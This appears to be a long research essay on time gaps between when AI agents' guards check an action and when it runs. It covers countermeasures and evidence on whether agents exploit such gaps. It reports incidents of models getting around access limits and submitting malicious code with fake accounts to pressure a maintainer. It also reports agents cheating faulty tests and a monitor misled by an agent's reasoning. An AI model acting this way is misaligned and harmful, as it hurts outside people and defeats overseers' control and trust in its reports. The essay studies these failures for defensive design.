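Other agents are an increasingly common source of changes. Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code can all start sub-agents that work in parallel. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Kimi Code started 20 sub-agents within 11 seconds to write parts of the same program in a shared workspace. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's. This overlap gave agents a chance to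 interfere with each other, but many of these pull requests probably never touched the same files.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of real interference between two agents on a cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. One agent listed the services running a faulty version of their software and set out to repair them. A second agent, which had to make a test copy of one of those services, read the version number at 4.5 seconds and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. At 8.2 seconds the first agent repaired the services on its list, which didn't include the new copy.

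Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version and was due to receive live traffic later. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the correct version. A guard that judged each action separately would have had little reason to block any of them.

### Three countermeasures for tool-using agents

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, carried out the first study of this problem in agents that use tools. They kept the 66 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks that needed at least two tool calls, and examined the correct sequence of calls for each by hand. They labelled a task vulnerable if a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, and that information could become false in between. Finding a free hour in a calendar and then booking it would qualify. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

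They tested three countermeasures with GPT-4o, now an old model:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | A model labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a program halts the agent before it completes such a pair | Detected 14% of the agent's vulnerable plans |
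| Tool fusing | A program combines a risky pair into one tool, so the language model doesn't run between the two calls | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Rewriting probably did little because the requests were explicit and left the agent few ways to carry them out. The monitor used only the tool descriptions, whereas the hand labels also took account of the request and the plan. The monitor detected only 25% of the vulnerable sequences, even among the benchmark's own correct ones. Fusing calls depends on the monitor to find the risky pairs, and it can't help if the model has to read the first result before choosing the second call.

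With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight trajectories to five, which could easily be chance.

The 12% is also surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans, or 83%, were vulnerable by the hand count. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. The combined test may have counted only vulnerabilities that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. In that case, the true remainder would be much larger than 8%.

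### Ten browser agents

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found only two on the check-to-use gap. One was Lilienthal and Hong's. In the other, Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites that changed while the agent was deciding what to do. They examined three kinds of change:

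- The layout moves, so that a click lands on something else.
- A value changes. For instance, a ticket rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a limit of $600 has decided to buy it.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change, and seven failed in every case. The other three handled layout changes because they identify a button by its place in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, but they failed when a price changed. Some failures were mild, such as reporting a share price that was a few seconds old.

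Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents. A program records changes to the page while the agent is planning. If it has recorded a relevant change by the time the agent is about to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check and in none with it, over ten runs of each. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no difference, presumably because it didn't shorten the gap.

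The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the gap from around ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. Only five of 2,000 attempts to make a change during the remaining gap succeeded, but an attacker who can try hundreds of times would probably succeed eventually.

The main drawback is that advertisements and other harmless updates can also stop the agent. The tests didn't measure how often this happens. On a page whose prices refresh every few seconds, an agent that needs ten seconds to plan might never get to act.

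### Approving the exact action

European payment rules tie the code that confirms an online payment to the amount and the payee, so the code becomes invalid if either changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this idea to agents. In its design, a gateway that the agent can't reach writes the proposed call in a standard form and computes a digest, a short code that is practically unique to that call. The approval covers this digest, and the gateway executes only the call it has stored. A call with a different payee would have a different digest, so the approval wouldn't apply to it.

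Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents. In eight, they could determine whether the call that ran had to match the one the user had approved. In four of those eight, the two calls could differ.

The approver also has to see the exact action, because an agent's description may leave something out. When 15 language models acted as approvers, replacing the agent's description with one generated from the call raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, though mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

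Codex uses exact approval when a user overrules its reviewer. According to OpenAI, the user can select a recently denied action and approve it for one retry in the same context. The approval doesn't extend to similar actions, so a user who wants five of them has to approve each one. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

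Even when a user approves an exact command, it can do more than they expect. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run one git command that saves changes. In 9 of 20 runs, a project setting caused the command to also save an edit that the user hadn't meant to include. In eight of those nine, the agent ran the command exactly as approved. Wang had set up the project to make this possible, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary projects.

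The project's setting was there before the approval, so the problem was that nobody examined it. A supporting file can also change after the approval. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) addresses this by tying an approval to the contents of the files that the approved file refers to. The more files the approval covers, the more often a harmless edit will cancel it.

### Checking again at the moment of use

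Just before an action runs, the harness can compare the current state with the state the guard checked. If they differ, the old verdict no longer applies and the guard has to check the action again. The harness can therefore detect that the action is undecided, and a strict default can stop it.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice payment and then blocks the supplier, so the earlier approval no longer authorises the payment. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) uses a similar rule for agents that share files. The system rejects an edit if the agent's view of the file is out of date, and the agent can retry with the current version.

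Claude Code's auto mode does part of this by showing its classifier the repository's current status before a destructive git command. Without that, the classifier would rely on the conversation, which might not mention a file the user edited a minute ago. Anthropic describes this only for destructive git commands, and the user could still edit a file while the classifier is running.

A second check usually takes little time, but the designer has to decide which changes matter. A check that covers too much stops the work over harmless changes, as on the pages with advertisements, while one that covers too little misses the change that makes the action harmful. An attacker could also keep the agent from ever acting by repeatedly changing the state, so the harness should limit retries and then ask the user.

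### Joining the check and the action

The gap disappears if the check is part of the action. For example, an agent could ask a server to delete a branch only if its latest commit is still the one the guard checked. The server would compare and delete in a single operation, so a colleague's new work couldn't arrive in between. Jiang and colleagues propose something similar for browsers, which currently can't check a page and click on it in one step. However, the server's operator or the browser's developer has to provide the combined operation, and it protects only against changes to what its condition mentions.

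Where no such operation exists, the harness can lock the file or branch so that nothing else can change it. A lock that covers only the final check and the action causes little delay. But if an agent planned its action around something it read ten minutes earlier, the lock would have to cover those ten minutes too, and other agents would have to wait.

Lyu and colleagues measured this cost on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources:

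| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lock everything an agent reads or changes until it finishes | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial, in which agents wait for each other |
| Restart an agent if something it read has changed | 0.93 times | 1.83 times as many tokens |
| Tell the agent about the change and let it repair its plan | 1.4 times | 1.15 times as many tokens |

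Without coordination, the agents were fast, but only 13% of trials ended correctly. The third method, Lyu and colleagues' own, relies on the agent to recognise which changes matter. An inexpensive model misjudged this in 5% of trials. That error rate may be acceptable among cooperating agents, but the method offers no protection against a misaligned agent that ignores the notice.

### Letting approvals expire

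Rashidi traces several kinds of security flaw to one cause: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". In the version of Claude Code that Wang tested, for example, an "always allow" rule didn't record which session the user created it in, so it also applied in later sessions.

A time limit on an approval limits the gap between the check and the action. If a file changes once an hour on average, an approval that lasts five minutes leaves at most an 8% chance that the file changes before the action runs. An approval that works only once stops the agent from repeating the action after circumstances have changed. PORTICO, one of the systems in Rashidi's survey, withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of its task that the permission was for.

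All of these lead to more requests for approval, and the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. Expiry also doesn't protect against a change made one second after approval, so actions that could do serious harm also need a check at the moment of use.

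## Whether AI agents exploit gaps in their guards

An agent can end up in a gap without looking for one. In Ji and colleagues' test, harmful edits skipped Claude Code's classifier. These edits would look a lot like evasion in a log, but the agents had only used the tool they had. So counting harmful actions that went unchecked isn't enough to tell whether agents aim for the gaps.

### What would count as evidence

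Chance, selection and deliberate choice predict different things, and a developer can test for each.

If only chance is at work, a monitor should fail to reach a verdict on harmful actions about as often as on harmless ones of the same kind and length. For example, it should time out no more often on a long script that deletes files than on a long script that copies them.

If training has selected for attempts that fall into the gap, their share should rise during training, but not in a similar training run where the gap is closed. An agent that acquired a habit this way might keep it even after being told that the gap no longer exists.

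If an agent deliberately exploits gaps in its guard, its behaviour should depend on whether it believes the guard is working. A tester could tell a random half of the agents that the guard is offline and the other half that it is working, without changing the guard. Suppose 20 of 200 agents attempt something harmful when they think the guard is offline, and 4 of 200 when they think it is working. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one in a thousand such tests, so what the agents were told probably caused it.

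An agent's written reasoning is useful but weaker evidence, because it may omit what drives the agent's actions or include reasons that don't hold up.

An agent may also exploit a gap deliberately just to finish the user's task, without any hidden goal. It can do the same damage as an agent with a hidden goal, but a clear instruction is much more likely to stop it.

### Workarounds in Anthropic's tests and internal use

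On 9 October 2026 the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of conduct by Claude:

- It ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in the software.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It reached data that a website had restricted with an access token or a fee.
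- It got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes cases from Anthropic's internal tests, in most of which Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and rates the conduct as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year. It has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

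The last item on the list comes closest to exploiting a gap in a guard, because the limit applied to the agent's own tool. This is unlikely to have happened by chance, since getting around a limit usually takes a different action from the one the limit stopped. But a list of cases isn't enough to tell whether the behavior was a habit learned in training or a decision made on the spot, and neither would require a goal beyond the task.

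An earlier review suggests the same. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes what the company found when it ran monitors over records of its recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, no model had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources. Models had made use of mistakes in how staff configured the sandbox, though none of this compromised outside systems. This is what one would expect if agents take the openings they come across, but also if the boundary was too strong to break.

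Anthropic has since added a classifier to flag attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags a call, it stops the call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than the caps on denials in Claude Code and Codex, because the agent can't try again.

### The attack on a software maintainer

The most serious public case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to its *Incident Report*, on 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Some models taking a cybersecurity test had been acting against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions in total.

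Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. Its task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, but it instead submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

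AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its general-release models were off. Because no guard was judging Mythos 5's actions, the incident is evidence about whether an agent holds back when nothing stops it, rather than about whether it evades a guard. An agent is in much the same position when an action is exempt from review.

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, it would go away once the model had the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. In long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the old conversation with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording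 that misdescribed real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue from there, with a simulator supplying the tools' responses so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. "Continued" here includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting one. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, 95% interval about 4% to 30%).

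This is a suitable test of intent because only the agent's information changed. It is good evidence against an honest mistake. It isn't evidence that Mythos 5 seeks out gaps in guards, because the added information was about the victim, not about who was watching. The result with the explicit ban also matters for designers, because stating the limit worked most of the time, while facts that only implied it had no visible effect.

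Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached the conclusion that let it continue the task. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was staged, although plenty of human developers have such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although that was the actual year. All of the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

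Anthropic found something similar in September when it assessed four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In replays, hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

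Other models responded more to evidence that their target was real or that the attack was unauthorised. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most replays.

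These cases also show that a model's statements about its beliefs are weak evidence of what it believes. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that view and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

### What newer models did

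AISI also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. Each gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
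| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a model that stops because something is too hard might continue when it gets easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

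Anthropic's models improved a lot after Mythos 5, but it isn't clear why. Mythos 5 said it might be in a test of alignment (whether it respects the limits people set) in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models did so far more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting the test. Anthropic hypothesises that newer training environments led to the improvement, at least for biased reasoning. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations, though both explanations could be partly right.

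A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being watched may behave worse on a route it thinks no guard checks.

Awareness of being in a simulation can also inflate attack rates. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool outputs were fabricated, and it might not have carried out some of its attacks if it had thought the targets were real. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) still treats the increase in attack rate over earlier OpenAI models as a concern worth publishing, and the attacks were outside the task's scope either way. Models also sometimes say they are in a simulation when they aren't. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal traffic.

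Rates vary widely with the set-up. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in such behaviour about 30% of the time. In AISI's challenges, the rates were 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two tests put the models in different situations and counted different things, so neither is much use for predicting how often an agent will misbehave in a real workplace.

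### A monitor that the agent's reasoning misled

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning to influence the monitor. It had convinced itself of a convenient conclusion, and the monitor accepted the same bad arguments. An agent can therefore weaken a monitor without intending to, which is a good reason to withhold the agent's prose from the classifier, as auto mode does.

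### Cheating on tests

More systematic evidence comes from experiments on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass anyway.

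Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Those figures come from a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

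| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Luna's cheating rate was 44% with no cheats in view, compared with 7% for agents working alone. Most of this difference seems to come from telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid told single agents this, 30 of 68 cheated, whereas only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not told this.

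The models' weights were fixed and the differences are too large to be chance, so the agents were responding to information about the check. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, even though the cheat was the same. Permission doesn't explain all of the copying, because a teammate's cheat also shows how to pass. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before the system had accepted anything. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

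All of this is only indirect evidence about guards. A test grades finished work, and passing it is part of the agent's task, so an agent that cheats is taking a forbidden shortcut to its assigned goal, whereas nobody asks an agent to get past its guard. The cheating agents also got a wrong verdict, while an undecided case has no verdict. Nobody outside the experiment stood to lose anything either. A model could easily cheat on unit tests but respect a block on deleting a colleague's branch, or do the reverse.

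Vaid's result suggests a risk for teams of agents that share a log. If an action runs after a timeout and the harness records it as "allowed", other agents may read the entry as approval and copy the action. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the risk is another reason to log timeouts separately.

### How training could favour whatever passes

Training can push an agent towards a gap in its guard even if the agent has no plan to exploit it and none of its actions are harmful. Suppose a developer trains an agent with its guard in place and rewards it only for finishing tasks. The guard sometimes blocks harmless steps, so the agent finishes 60% of the tasks it attempts by the ordinary route. It finishes 80% of those it attempts by a route that the guard doesn't examine. At first it uses that route for 10% of its attempts.

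The Price equation gives the change in the share of attempts that use the unexamined route as Cov(w, z)/w̄. Here w is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and z is 1 if the attempt uses the unexamined route and 0 if it doesn't. If 10% of attempts use that route and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 60% of the time, the average success rate w̄ is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62. The covariance is 0.08 − 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.018, so the share rises by 0.018/0.62, or 2.9 percentage points, in one round. If nothing else changes, it reaches about 66% after ten rounds. Real training moves in smaller steps. The share rises in this example even if the agent doesn't know that a guard exists.

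Soubki and colleagues show the same effect in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality, but the actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function never changed.

In the guard example, the pressure disappears if both routes succeed equally often, so a developer can either examine both routes or reduce false positives on the ordinary one. The pressure also disappears if the developer trains the model without the guard and adds it later, but then the agent gets no practice at accepting a refusal.

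Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety research group Redwood Research, measures how strongly training favours or disfavours a trait. The researchers verified it on several training set-ups. Given how a trait correlates with reward in a particular training run, the framework accounts for the trait becoming more or less common. Whether skipping the guard correlates with reward is a separate, empirical question.

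The framework also makes a prediction about reward-seeking. With the same amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. A trick that works in one environment out of a thousand earns reward only there, while doing what the grader rewards earns it everywhere. But doing the task as intended also earns reward nearly everywhere, so the prediction does not follow from the algebra alone. It also depends on which strategy the model tries more often and which one succeeds more.

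The evidence so far is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader rewarded one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training more often did what the grader rewarded. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect.

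Reward-seeking is also easy to confuse with reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines a reward-seeking model as one that actively reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it, whether or not it cheats. In one of his examples, a model could fake its way past some tests but does the work properly because it expects a grader to notice. By the same logic, an agent could break no rules under a reliable guard and change its behaviour once it learns that the guard has stopped working.

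Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the motivated reasoning in the AISI incident arose because training favoured models whose reasoning reaches conclusions that help finish the task. Anthropic found instances of biased reasoning in its training records, but they didn't become more common as training went on, so its training environments don't seem to reward the habit directly. It found no single root cause, but adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

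### The evidence against deliberate targeting

In the spring of 2026, when auto mode was new, Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. That statement depended on how well the company had searched, and some later findings make it look less solid. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment had happened in January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the company didn't find it until August.

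The statement has held up fairly well on the narrower question of goals, though. In those four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence or evade oversight. Mythos 5 did deceive people in the AISI incident, but the deception AISI describes targeted an outside maintainer and served its assigned task. AISI also thinks the most likely motive was finishing the task, although it says this is hard to analyse.

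In the September assessment, Anthropic also scanned about 481 million records, and a model reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The review found no further cases as severe as the four. This is reassuring about attacks on outside systems but provides little evidence about timeouts, because an agent that exploited a slow guard inside a sandbox would leave no sign of internet access, so the model would not have reviewed its records.

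Some evidence comes from tests designed to look for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four frontier models work as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. The test was limited because those models are older than Mythos 5 and two of them often refused to take part in safety-related work. In other staged scenarios, Anthropic has seen models act against a user's instructions for reasons of their own, such as protecting another model, and in some cases alter records or hide a code change. These scenarios show that models can behave this way under conditions researchers arranged, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

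OpenAI warns that nobody should treat Auto-review as protection against a scheming model. The warning describes what the reviewer can't stop, and OpenAI would have reason to give it even if no model had ever schemed, so it doesn't settle whether agents exploit gaps in their guards. Similarly, AI control research uses red teams to test safeguards on the assumption that the model is hostile, so it measures what a model could get past if it tried, not whether it would try.

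No public source appears to show a model deliberately seeking a timeout or an abstention. The closest evidence is Liu and Xia's toy experiment, in which agents learned to send messages by the less inspected route, but they learned this through selection under a penalty. In Anthropic's October review, Claude deliberately got around restrictions, but it did so to get its work done, and the restrictions were limits on access rather than guards that had failed to return a verdict.

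The lack of evidence that agents exploit gaps in their guards is weak reassurance, because hardly anyone has been in a position to observe it. The models in the most serious incidents ran without the safeguards that might have timed out. Many guards don't record why a case was undecided, so a pattern could go unnoticed in ordinary use. AISI's replay method could check for this with fairly little effort. A tester could take the summary of a long task, add a line saying that the guard has stopped responding, and compare the agent's next steps with those in runs where the line says the guard is working. The main difficulty would be that a model might recognise the test and behave well in both sets of runs.
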